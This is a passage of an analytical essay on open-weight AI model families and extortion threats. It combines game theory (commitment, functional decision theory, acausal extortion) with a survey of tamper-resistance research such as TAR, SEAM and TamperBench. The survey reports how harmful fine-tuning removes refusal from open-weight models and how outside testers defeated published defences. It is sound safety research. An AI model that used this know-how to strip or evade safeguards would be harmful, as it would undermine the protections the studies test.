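Bagwell's argument holds only if the observer is certain, before looking, of what the other side has done. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that real observers hardly ever are, because they may doubt the other side's rationality, preferences or beliefs. An observer in doubt has a use for information, so the other side has a reason to act in a way that looks good when observed.

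This fits open-weight families well, since some operators will accidentally run a version that gives in. Suppose a threatener's reading of which version an operator runs is 99% accurate. If more than about one operator in 500 runs a version that gives in, a reading of "gives in" raises the chance that the target would yield above the threat threshold, so the threatener should make the threat. If it threatens only then, an operator whose agent refuses loses 1.5 on average, because the threatener misreads its version 1% of the time, while an operator whose agent gives in loses 99. Refusing is clearly better, and the reading errors hardly matter.

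*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action leaves the leader no better off than if the action were invisible. If the observer is sure what it would find, it has no reason to look, and if it doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value here too if players sometimes make mistakes.

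Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a leader who doesn't know whether the follower can see its choice. In their market example, the leader commits in a pure equilibrium only if the chance of being seen is at least 75%, because it gains a lot by cheating unseen. In the threat game, a far lower chance is enough. Suppose some threateners can see exactly which version a target runs and the rest see nothing, stray threats arrive 1% of the time, and the operator doesn't know which kind of threatener it will meet.

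| Share of threateners who can see the version | Can deterrence last? | Can general extortion last? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | No | Yes |
| 0.5% to 34% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 34% | Yes | No |

The lower figure comes from the same saving of 0.5. If threateners who can't see which version is running expect refusal, an operator that swaps saves 0.5 on stray threats but loses about 99 more whenever it meets a threatener who can see the swap. A one-in-200 chance of meeting one is enough to make swapping a net loss. The upper figure applies when threateners who can't see the version expect everyone to give in. An operator that installs the refusing version then loses 150 to each of them but avoids threats from those who can see it. This is better than losing 100 every time once about a third of threateners can see the version. Between the two figures, either deterrence or extortion can sustain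 itself, depending on what threateners expect at the start.

### A reputation for refusing

An operator that expects many threats might hope to build a reputation by refusing the first few. Economists have studied this in the chain store game, in which a firm with branches in several towns faces a possible competitor in each town, one after another. The firm can fight each competitor that enters, at a loss, or share the market. Kreps and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small probability that the firm is predisposed to fight can keep competitors out until near the end, because even a firm without this predisposition will fight early on to appear to have it.

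In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) asked what happens if the tough firm has to choose its toughness. In their version, a few firms can bind themselves in advance to a plan for every town, but competitors see the plan imperfectly or not at all. Competitors then enter every market, and no firm ever fights.

The same argument applies to the town game, where competitors are the threateners and fighting is refusal, because the payoffs in each town match the threat game's apart from scale. Suppose operators that can bind themselves plan to refuse some threats. In the last encounter where they plan to refuse, refusing cannot discourage later threats, which come anyway, so the plan makes sense only if it prevents the threat in that encounter. But operators that cannot bind themselves will have copied the others' behaviour until then, so the threatener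 has learned nothing about which kind it faces. If fewer than five in six operators can bind themselves, the threatener makes the threat. An operator that can bind itself would then have done better by planning to give in, so there can be no last planned refusal, and therefore none at all.

This reasoning holds only if the players know which encounter is last, and Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude random plans, which might preserve some of the value of commitment. Their result also depends on why the tough firms are tough. If many operators run the original version because they never thought about threats, and that version happens to refuse, they resemble Kreps and Wilson's predisposed firms. Their refusals can support a reputation that also benefits calculating operators. But if operators refuse only to deter threats and can swap versions unseen, threateners have no such reason to believe them.

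### Paying visibly for an agent

The same difficulty arises when people send human agents to bargain for them. Katz showed in 1991 that hiring an agent under a contract outsiders can't see doesn't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, according to Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002). Katz's result anticipates the theorem about undetectable deviations, with a secret contract in place of a secret program.

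Koçkesen and Ok showed that an unseen contract can still make refusal credible if outsiders can at least see that someone has hired an agent. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder answering for itself accepts $1. If it instead pays an agent to answer in its place, the proposer sees the agent but not the contract. Paying an agent to accept $1 would make no sense, since the responder could have accepted it for free. The proposer should therefore conclude that the contract rewards the agent for refusing $1, and offer $5. This works as long as the agent costs less than $4 in total.

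An operator could try something similar by visibly paying for a specialised negotiating model that would be a waste of money unless it refused threats. Using an AI agent would not be enough, because companies use them for many reasons unrelated to threats. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the responder and its agent cannot renegotiate the contract once the game begins. An unseen swap is such a renegotiation, because the operator can visibly pay for the refusing model and then run a different one when a threat arrives.

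A threatener may still be able to predict a swap that it cannot see. In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a deviation is undetectable only if it leaves the opponent's belief unchanged, and that belief can depend on what the opponent knows about the operator as well as the software. Suppose a threatener knows an operator well enough to predict whether it would secretly replace a refusing version to save 0.5. The threatener's belief will then differ between an operator that would make the swap and one that would not, even if both announce the same version and nobody inspects either machine. Refusal can then deter without proof of which weights are running, because the threatener predicts which version the operator will choose as well as how that version will behave.

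## Are the altered versions the same decision-maker as the original?

If a threatener holds back because it predicts refusal, it matters whose decision it is predicting. Some altered versions reason about a threat the same way the original does and reach the same answer, so the original can treat its own choice as settling theirs too. A version trained to give in will do so whatever the original decides. If enough versions are trained this way, even the theories of rational choice that favour refusing threats recommend giving in.

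### Choosing for every copy at once

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They decide in separate rooms, so neither can influence the other. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, which is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, and both leave with $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because the twins reason the same way and so will make the same choice.

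The twins are linked like two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of seeing it on the other. Two calculators that both happen to be pink are not linked in this way, because the second would still be pink if the first were green.

Accurately predicting a decision procedure's output also counts as running the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing even after the blackmail letter arrives, because people who refuse rarely get one. But this recommendation depends on how accurate her predictions are. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing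 costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying. Paying becomes the better choice once her error rate passes 0.1%.

Updateless decision theory is closely related. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, including that someone has threatened it. The two theories imply the same response to a simple threat.

In the threat game, an agent loses 100 by giving in to a threat and 150 by refusing, so refusing is the better policy as long as a refuser's chance of being threatened anyway is below two-thirds. That threshold is far lower in the blackmail example, where the loss from refusing a threat is a thousand times the loss from paying.

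### Which versions still run the same procedure?

An exact copy of the original, with the same instructions, runs the same procedure. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) points out that an exact copy of an AI agent needs the same compression, surrounding software and prompt as well as the same weights, and that agents rarely meet exact copies of themselves. If an operator's prompt tells the original model to pay any demand under $500, the prompt determines whether it pays such a demand.

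Changing a model's weights, on the other hand, can leave its decision procedure intact. A version without safety refusals might still reason about threats exactly as the original does, and a compressed copy probably reasons in nearly the same way. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models' willingness to cooperate depended on whether they expected the other side to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model.

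A version fine-tuned to give in differs from the original in how it decides whether to refuse. The two may share a name, a writing style and nearly all their knowledge, but these similarities don't make them the same decision-maker.

Other versions may keep the original's decision theory but lose the judgement needed to apply it. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni argues that agents with the same decision theory can still differ in how they model a problem and what evidence about others they notice. For example, a version fine-tuned for customer service might still have a policy of refusing threats but mistake one for a complaint and offer a refund.

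There is no agreed way to tell whether two procedures are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares say that inferring the links between procedures from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### When some versions give in regardless

Suppose that 10% of the agents a threatener might meet will give in regardless, and the other 90% decide as the original does. If the original refuses, only 10% give in. That is below the threshold of about 17% at which threats become worthwhile, so nobody makes them and the agents lose nothing. If the original gives in, all the agents do and each loses 100, so functional decision theory recommends refusing.

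Now suppose the fixed share is 20%. Threats come even if the original and everything that decides like it refuse, so refusing costs 150 and giving in costs 100. Under the same theory, the original should now give in, although it hasn't changed.

| Always give in | Always refuse | Decide as the original does | Original's result if it refuses | Original's result if it gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
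| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0 | −100 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | −150 | −100 |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the compliant share is 10% if the original refuses and 15% if it gives in. Both are below the threshold, so the original's choice does not affect whether anyone makes threats.

People who alter copies of a model can therefore change the best policy for the original. If the original refuses out of trained habit, it will go on refusing and lose an extra 50 each time. If it decides to refuse by reasoning, news about altered versions could change its answer, and the answers of all the versions that reason like it. An exaggerated report of how many versions give in could then lead nearly all of them to give in.

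But a model will rarely know the fixed share, and uncertainty favours refusing. Suppose the original thinks that 10% and 20% are equally likely, and that threateners know the true figure. Its average loss is 75 if it refuses and 100 if it gives in. It should give in only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the fixed share is above the threshold.

A later threatener who can't tell the versions apart has the same reason to make threats as the first one had, however often the original has refused. This weakens the argument that refusing is still worthwhile at 20% because it discourages later threateners. A smaller difficulty is that a threatener who carries out a threat may gain a reputation for ruthlessness, which makes its next threat more credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes this effect but expects the damage to the threatener's reputation to outweigh it in most cases.

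Refusing helps much more if threateners model the original separately, because those who know that it refuses leave it alone, even if most of the family would give in. If just over a third of threateners can do this, the original would do better to refuse at any fixed share, as it would if the same proportion could see which version is running. But it is difficult to recognise the original from its answers alone.

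### A threatener that has already committed

A threatener may also have committed to carrying out a threat before it knew the target's policy, perhaps because it expected a different one. DiGiovanni objects that a policy of refusal isn't enough to prevent threats, because it can't deter a threatener who has already committed in this way.

DiGiovanni explains why it might not be foolish to commit without first checking the other side's commitment, using two agents, Alice and Bob, who bargain through programs. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice may have written her program to demand more from anyone who has read it, because someone who looks is probably prepared to adapt. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict. If Alice reasons the same way, they can end up making incompatible demands.

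Altered versions make a threatener more likely to guess wrong about whether a model will give in. If three models from the same family have given in to it, the threatener can reasonably expect a fourth to do the same.

Samin, in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, argues that the order of commitments shouldn't affect the reply. A target that gives in to whoever commits first encourages threateners to commit early. Samin compares a committed threatener to a stone with "Threat" written on it, which will do the same thing whatever the target says. The target should still answer the stone like any other threatener, because this policy leads to fewer stones. In the threat game, the target loses an extra 50 by refusing a threatener that has already committed. A policy of refusing is still better for the target if fewer than two-thirds of threateners would commit regardless of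 what they expect the target to do.

This answer works only if most threateners respond to their targets' policies. A commenter on Samin's post observes that threateners have as much reason to ignore their targets' policies as the targets have to ignore those of the threateners.

Publishing the weights makes the position slightly less symmetrical. The original can't detect who has downloaded it, so it can't carry out a clause like Alice's, and a threatener loses nothing by checking how the original responds. The threatener therefore has one less reason to commit without checking first, although it still won't know whether it is facing the original.

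Samin doesn't recommend refusing every time. Suppose someone offers a player $4 out of $10, when a fair share would be $5, and neither gets anything if the player refuses. The player should accept slightly less than five-sixths of the time. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 they would keep by making a fair offer, and the player still gets the $4 in most cases. By the same rule, a target in the threat game could give in to slightly less than one threat in six.

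Altered versions that always give in reduce how often the rest of the family can give in before threats become profitable. If 10% of agents always give in, the others can each give in to only about 7% of threats. Once that share reaches 17%, the others can't give in to any.

### Versions that are only partly alike

Many altered versions will be neither exact copies of the original nor models trained to give in. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that know nothing about each other except a number measuring how differently they make the decision at hand.

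In their example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent has a cut-off. It sees the difference between the two cut-offs plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that total is no larger than its own cut-off. If both cut-offs are 1, both agents always cooperate.

Suppose one player tries to take advantage by lowering its agent's cut-off to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so both agents see differences between 0.1 and 1.1. The altered agent defects 20% of the time and the other defects 10% of the time, so the player who made the change gets 2.9 on average instead of 3. Small changes leave the player worse off because the other agent detects them, if only imperfectly. If the difference they see didn't respond to the change, defecting would be the better choice, as usual.

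With a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support every outcome that full transparency can. In the threat game, these again include both successful extortion and successful refusal. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also gives conditions under which the best stable outcome is equally good for both players, but they require the players to be in the same position, which a threatener and its target are not.

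The idea applies better to the targets' relations with each other, because they are in the same position. Each is safe if enough of the others refuse, so a target could refuse only when the others are sufficiently like it. Suppose 10% of a family's agents always give in, 60% are exact copies of the original, and 30% are near-copies that usually follow the original's choice and otherwise give in. If the near-copies follow it 90% of the time, 13% of the family gives in when the original refuses, and refusal works. If they follow it only half the time, 25% gives in, and refusal fails. For refusal to work, the near-copies must follow the original at least 78% of the time.

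Kundu and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which all players are in the same position. If agents treat their own change of plan as evidence that similar agents will change too, near-copies do almost as well as exact copies. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of agents grows. With one partner that is 95% likely to follow the agent's change, the shortfall is at most 5% of the range between the best and worst payoffs, but with ten such partners it can be as much as 40%.

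They also tested whether language models reason like this, by giving nine of them a similarity score before a prisoner's dilemma. Six, including the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score because it tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores. So the models differed in whether they treated a copy's decision as linked to their own, and an original that doesn't treat them as linked would have no reason of this kind to refuse threats.

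The models were also poor judges of which similarities mattered. The test used to produce the similarity score made almost no difference to their responses, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high. An original that made this mistake could assume that versions trained to give in would decide as it does, and refuse even when too few others would.

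This kind of cooperation may also not survive further training. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports experiments in which two neural networks learned a more complex prisoner's dilemma by repeatedly adapting to each other. Without preparation, they generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, the networks began by cooperating almost fully but quickly lost some of that cooperation as they adapted to each other. Of 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average score was −2.8, where −1 is full cooperation and −5 is full defection. Fine-tuning a published model could similarly weaken a habit of refusing together with similar agents, even if nobody intended it.

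### An acausal threatener with the published weights

An acausal threat works only if each side can model the other. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, describes the two agents as simulating each other. Humans make poor targets, for reasons Yudkowsky gave in a 2014 statement quoted in a later LessWrong post, *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Carrying out the threat gains the threatener nothing, so it would rather make the target believe the threat and then not carry it out. The target could rule this out only with very detailed knowledge of the threatener, which Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had.

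Publishing a model's weights would let a future AI system with an archived copy run the model in any situation and see whether it complied. The model would still know almost nothing about the threatener, including whether it existed or would carry out its threat. The model could imagine countless other threateners with conflicting demands, so it would have little reason to obey any particular one. This changes if the model can also study the threatener's weights. A commenter on the later post worries about this kind of case, because the reassurance depends on one side being human.

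Two agents that simulate each other could go on forever, each simulating the other's simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe programs that avoid this. The simplest has a small probability of cooperating without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its action, so the chain eventually ends. In a more elaborate design, a program can't determine whether it is running for real or inside another program's simulation.

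An open-weight model is in much the same position when it receives a demand, because the threatener may be testing a private copy. So even causal decision theory can recommend refusing. If this is a test, refusing prevents the real threat and saves the real target 100. If the threat is real, refusing increases the loss by 50. A model that cares about the real target's losses should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of a test is above one-third. If the threatener runs thousands of tests before each real threat, that chance is very high.

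The threatener also has to decide which versions to model. It could simulate every published version and threaten only those that comply. The original's refusal would then protect it whatever the other versions did. But simulation takes a lot of compute, and the later post quotes an argument by Critch that distant agents would rely more on short proofs or arguments about each other. A short argument about how "models of this family" behave would cover the original and its altered versions together, so the share of versions that comply would matter again.

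This share covers only the versions that would work out the threat. Suppose 300 of a family's 1,000 agents would give in to an ordinary demand. If only 50 agents ever think about distant threateners, and 4 of those 50 would comply, the relevant share is 8%. The family is then exposed to ordinary threats but not to acausal ones.

The timing of commitments matters even when agents have had no contact. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and also cowards, because they yield to commitments they already know about. Each therefore wants to commit before learning about the others. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and doing so too early can be disastrous. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but disagree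 slightly about what counts as a fair demand, so they are locked into a war when they meet years later.

"Before" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to dates. A published model has an advantage because its weights don't change after release, so a threatener that studies them later has to treat the model's refusal as fixed. Altered versions weaken that advantage, because someone who has since learned about the threatener can make a version that yields to it. A threatener that foresees this may commit to its threat despite the original's refusal.

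Kokotajlo adds that bluffing is impossible when others can observe an agent's thoughts. The original model in an open-weight family is close to that position, since anyone can run it and check whether it pays after saying it won't. An operator with an unpublished version can still bluff.

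## Can weights be made to keep their refusal when someone modifies them?

If a model family's refusal survived modification, altered versions would do little to weaken the family's credibility. So far nobody has built an open-weight model whose refusal survives a serious attempt to remove it. Defences do better against careless modification, and they keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject more reliably than they keep it unwilling to help. Ignorance does little to protect a model against threats, because giving in rarely takes special knowledge. But even partial resistance to threats would be enough if it kept the share of agents that give in below the threat threshold.

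Weights are tamper-resistant if they keep a safeguard when someone modifies them. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) set the modest goal of making a model require so much data or computing to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, they made an early type of language model hard to retrain to identify people's gender, while it could still learn to classify their professions.

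### Training against simulated modification

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, rehearses the modification during training. In each round it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps and measures how much of the safeguard is left. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will keep more of it. Over many rounds, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

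λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ).

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after one simulated modification.
- T, the tamper-resistance loss, measures how far that modification has defeated the safeguard. It is low if the safeguard is still working.
- E is the average over different simulated modifications, so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one.
- R, the retain loss, measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities. It adds the model's errors in predicting harmless text to the squared distance between its internal activity on that text and the activity of the model TAR started from.
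- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 to protect against recovering biological knowledge, and 0.1 and 1 to protect refusal.

Without R, replacing the weights with random numbers would be an excellent solution, since nobody could get anything harmful out of the result.

The choice of T mattered a lot. The obvious choice, making the modifier's training error as large as possible, failed because the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of the modification and recovered soon afterwards. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead made T low when the modified copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next words, meaning it is guessing. This eventually worked throughout the simulated modification. For refusal, T is low when the modified copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

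They tested the protected models against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR model after modification (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR before modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
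| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept scores on dangerous knowledge close to the guessing level, but it considerably reduced the model's general knowledge. It did much less to preserve refusal, even in its developers' own tests. After modification, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

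### Making harmful training ruin the model

Another approach lets the modification succeed but makes the resulting model useless. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors on the training examples. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) compute one gradient for harmful examples and another for harmless ones, and train the model until the two point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning that makes the model better at answering harmful requests therefore makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

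Their method, SEAM, minimises the sum of three losses. The self-destructive loss is the similarity between the two gradients, which ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions. The unlearning loss pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that a modifier needs more steps and does more damage in the process. The third loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

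The protection lowered a 7-billion-weight model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and people could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. The model stayed safe after mild harmful fine-tuning, and its general score dropped below 30% after the most intense kind. None of the modifications in the main tests produced a model that was both harmful and useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test very large models, and that someone might design a modification that preserves the abilities SEAM is supposed to destroy.

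### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM both start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning it at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. They used a word list to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In the other, they used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

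The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of biological text, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. That is a large improvement, but the fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two processors, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be the larger obstacle. Their dataset was part of a project that cost over $200,000, and it covered only relatively harmless material chosen as a stand-in for dangerous material.

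A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on the questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. An additional defence made the models worse at using such passages, but further training undid this effect. How well filtering works also depends on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

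### What outside testers found

Defences have usually looked stronger when their inventors tested them than when other people did. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers find that the best methods resist several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one step usually uses several examples. Direct comparisons between models are more informative.

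Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of modification, including innocent fine-tuning that might weaken refusal by accident. For each pairing of model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit kept a ruined model that agrees to everything from counting as dangerous. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case.

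The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights, but larger ones did no better. Two models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored 0.88 and 0.93. Some small models scored lower than large ones, mainly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. They refused about as rarely as the large models did.

Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fitted with defences. The undefended version scored 0.88 in its worst case. TAR lowered this by 0.12, and the modified TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended one. But even before modification, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, partly because some of its answers were in the wrong format. The other four defences hardly changed how often the model refused after malicious modification, though one of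 them, CRL, reduced the damage from innocent fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of modifications. One defence, SDD, is meant to degrade a model that someone trains on harmful material, much like SEAM, but on two of the models it left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level. TamperBench did not test SEAM or models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, so it shows that existing ways of protecting refusal fail, but not that every kind of tamper-resistance does. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) did test SEAM, along with TAR, and found that people could still get harmful answers from models protected by either one because the underlying knowledge remained.

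Results can also change sharply with the test. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR model on biology in five settings. In three of them, its accuracy rose from 29% to over 60% in fewer than 80 steps on average, while in another it was still at 31% after 510 steps. A developer who reported only the last result would make the defence look very durable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem after several case studies and recommend that developers limit their claims to a narrow, clearly defined kind of attacker.

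*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a newer method that simulates much longer modifications than TAR does. PATCHER records the total change that a long modification makes to the weights and reuses it over many rounds of defence, which saves the computation of a new simulation each time. The main result comes from one of three datasets used to modify the model, where PATCHER cut harmful compliance by 53% to 68% relative to the next best method. On another dataset, compliance with one set of requests fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Across all combinations of dataset and request set, the protected model complied with between 16% and 71% of harmful requests. The main tests used a small model with 1.5 billion weights.

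In the same tests, models protected by TAR complied more often after modification than models with ordinary safety training in all nine combinations. PATCHER's developers may not have tuned TAR as carefully as their own method, but TAR did far worse here than in its original results.

Rosati and colleagues point out that no existing method of resisting retraining is guaranteed to work. They prove that, for a broad class of defences that slow retraining, someone who knows enough about the defence can restore the original speed by making the model larger, using resources that grow only in proportion to its size. They conclude that stronger protection will need methods that do something other than slow training.

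### How much resistance would be enough against threats?

A single failure of the defence can be enough to let users get help with harmful requests, because they can choose the version that complies. They can also switch to another model family. Henderson and colleagues observe that restricting access to one model achieves little when an equally capable one is freely available. Protecting one model's weights has the same limitation.

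A threatener has to deal with whichever agent the target runs, so a defence that often fails can still deter threats. Careless fine-tuning would make some agents give in, much as training on persuasion made the small model in the charity games far more generous. Suppose that out of every 100 agents in a family, 15 would give in because of such accidents and 5 because their operators wanted them to. A defence that prevents half the accidents and none of the deliberate cases would reduce the share that gives in from 20% to 12.5%. That is below the threshold of about 17%, so threats would no longer be worth making.

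Existing defences protect better against accidents than against determined modifiers. Hossain and colleagues tried a milder modification, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's fell only to 0.41. Neither of the two defences they tuned helped much against the full-strength modification. These tests all concerned harmful requests, and nobody appears to have tested whether such a defence would stop sales training from making a model give in to threats.

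The effort needed to deliberately defeat a safeguard is nearly irrelevant once the modified model can be shared. Suppose that effort is equivalent to a loss of 5,000 in the units of the threat game, and 1,000 operators then download the result. Each operator's share is 5, if they bear any of it at all. By comparison, an operator in a family that everyone threatens saves 50 per threat by giving in.

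Operators can't share a loss of quality in the same way, because everyone who runs the poorer version suffers it. Suppose the altered version does its ordinary work worse, a loss to the operator of 2 per occasion when a threat could arrive. If threats are rare accidents that arrive on 1% of those occasions, running a version that gives in reduces the operator's expected loss from threats by only 0.5, so the operator keeps the original. If threateners already threaten everyone, it reduces that loss by 50, and the operator switches. A small loss of quality in altered versions can therefore preserve deterrence where threateners already expect refusal, but it can't restore deterrence once they threaten everyone.

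This favours SEAM's approach over TAR's, at least in principle. TAR makes the protected original worse, which gives operators a reason to choose a different model family. SEAM is designed to put nearly all the loss on the altered versions. In practice those versions may lose little, since every model in TamperBench became much more harmful while keeping at least 90% of its knowledge score.

A successful defence would also make it easier for a threatener to tell whether an agent will refuse. Fingerprints can often identify an agent's family but not its version. If nearly all versions refused, knowing the family would be enough. One well-protected family's refusal could then be credible even if other families were easy to alter, as long as threateners could tell the families apart. That wouldn't help with harmful requests, because the user would pick another family.

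An operator who wants an agent to give in may not have to modify the weights, however. The operator can instruct the model to pay any demand under $500, or write an ordinary program that pays before the model sees the message. To resist the instruction, the model would have to refuse its own operator's directions about settling a dispute. Many businesses would not buy such an agent, and there are good reasons to want people to be able to overrule it. The program would work no matter how well the weights kept their refusal.

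### Why ignorance doesn't stop a model giving in

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for removing dangerous knowledge but not for preventing harmful propensities. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so removing that part leaves a gap that is hard to fill. A propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, doesn't need precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues read the evidence the same way.

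Giving in to a threat depends mostly on an agent's propensities rather than its capabilities. To hand over money, an agent needs to be able to agree and to use its everyday payment system, and no developer could remove those abilities and still have a useful negotiator.

Removing descriptions of extortion from the training data might backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies of models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to talk into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model has to understand bad behaviour to resist it. A model that had never read about protection rackets could pay an extortionist because it mistook the demand for an overdue invoice.

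SEAM could face a related difficulty if someone adapted it to threats. It would work only if training a model to give in pulled the model in a different direction from ordinary training. Giving in to a threat resembles accepting a reasonable offer, whereas writing a pathogen recipe is quite unlike writing a polite email. A model that stopped working when someone trained it to give in might therefore also stop working when a company trained it to close sales.

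A model's ignorance does help if the threatener is demanding dangerous knowledge. For example, it might threaten to ruin a company unless the company's agent explains how to make a toxin. If the agent's model never learned how, it has nothing useful to hand over, even if it is willing. The threatener could supply the relevant papers and demand help with them, but it would first have to find much of the information itself.

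### Agents that cannot pay

An operator can also protect an agent that might give in to threats by denying it access to anything a threatener would want, as with Schelling's time-locked bank vault. An agent that can't make payments or read the customer database can't be threatened into paying or leaking the data. The restriction lies outside the weights, so it applies equally to the original model, an altered version, and a model from another family that the operator swapped in unseen.

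A partial restriction also helps, because the less an agent can pay, the larger the share of agents that must be ready to give in before threats become profitable. In the threat game, capping the payment at 20 instead of 100 raises this threshold from about 17% to 50%, and capping it at 5 raises it to 80%. The cap has to apply to the total over time, or the threatener could collect the original 100 in twenty instalments of 5.

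These restrictions make a purchasing agent much less useful if they stop it from spending money. For large payments, a one-day delay may be a better compromise, since the agent can still do most of its work and the operator has time to notice a suspicious payment and cancel it. The restrictions must also cover everything else of value that the agent controls, because an agent without a bank account may still be able to sign a bad contract or delete a competitor's order.

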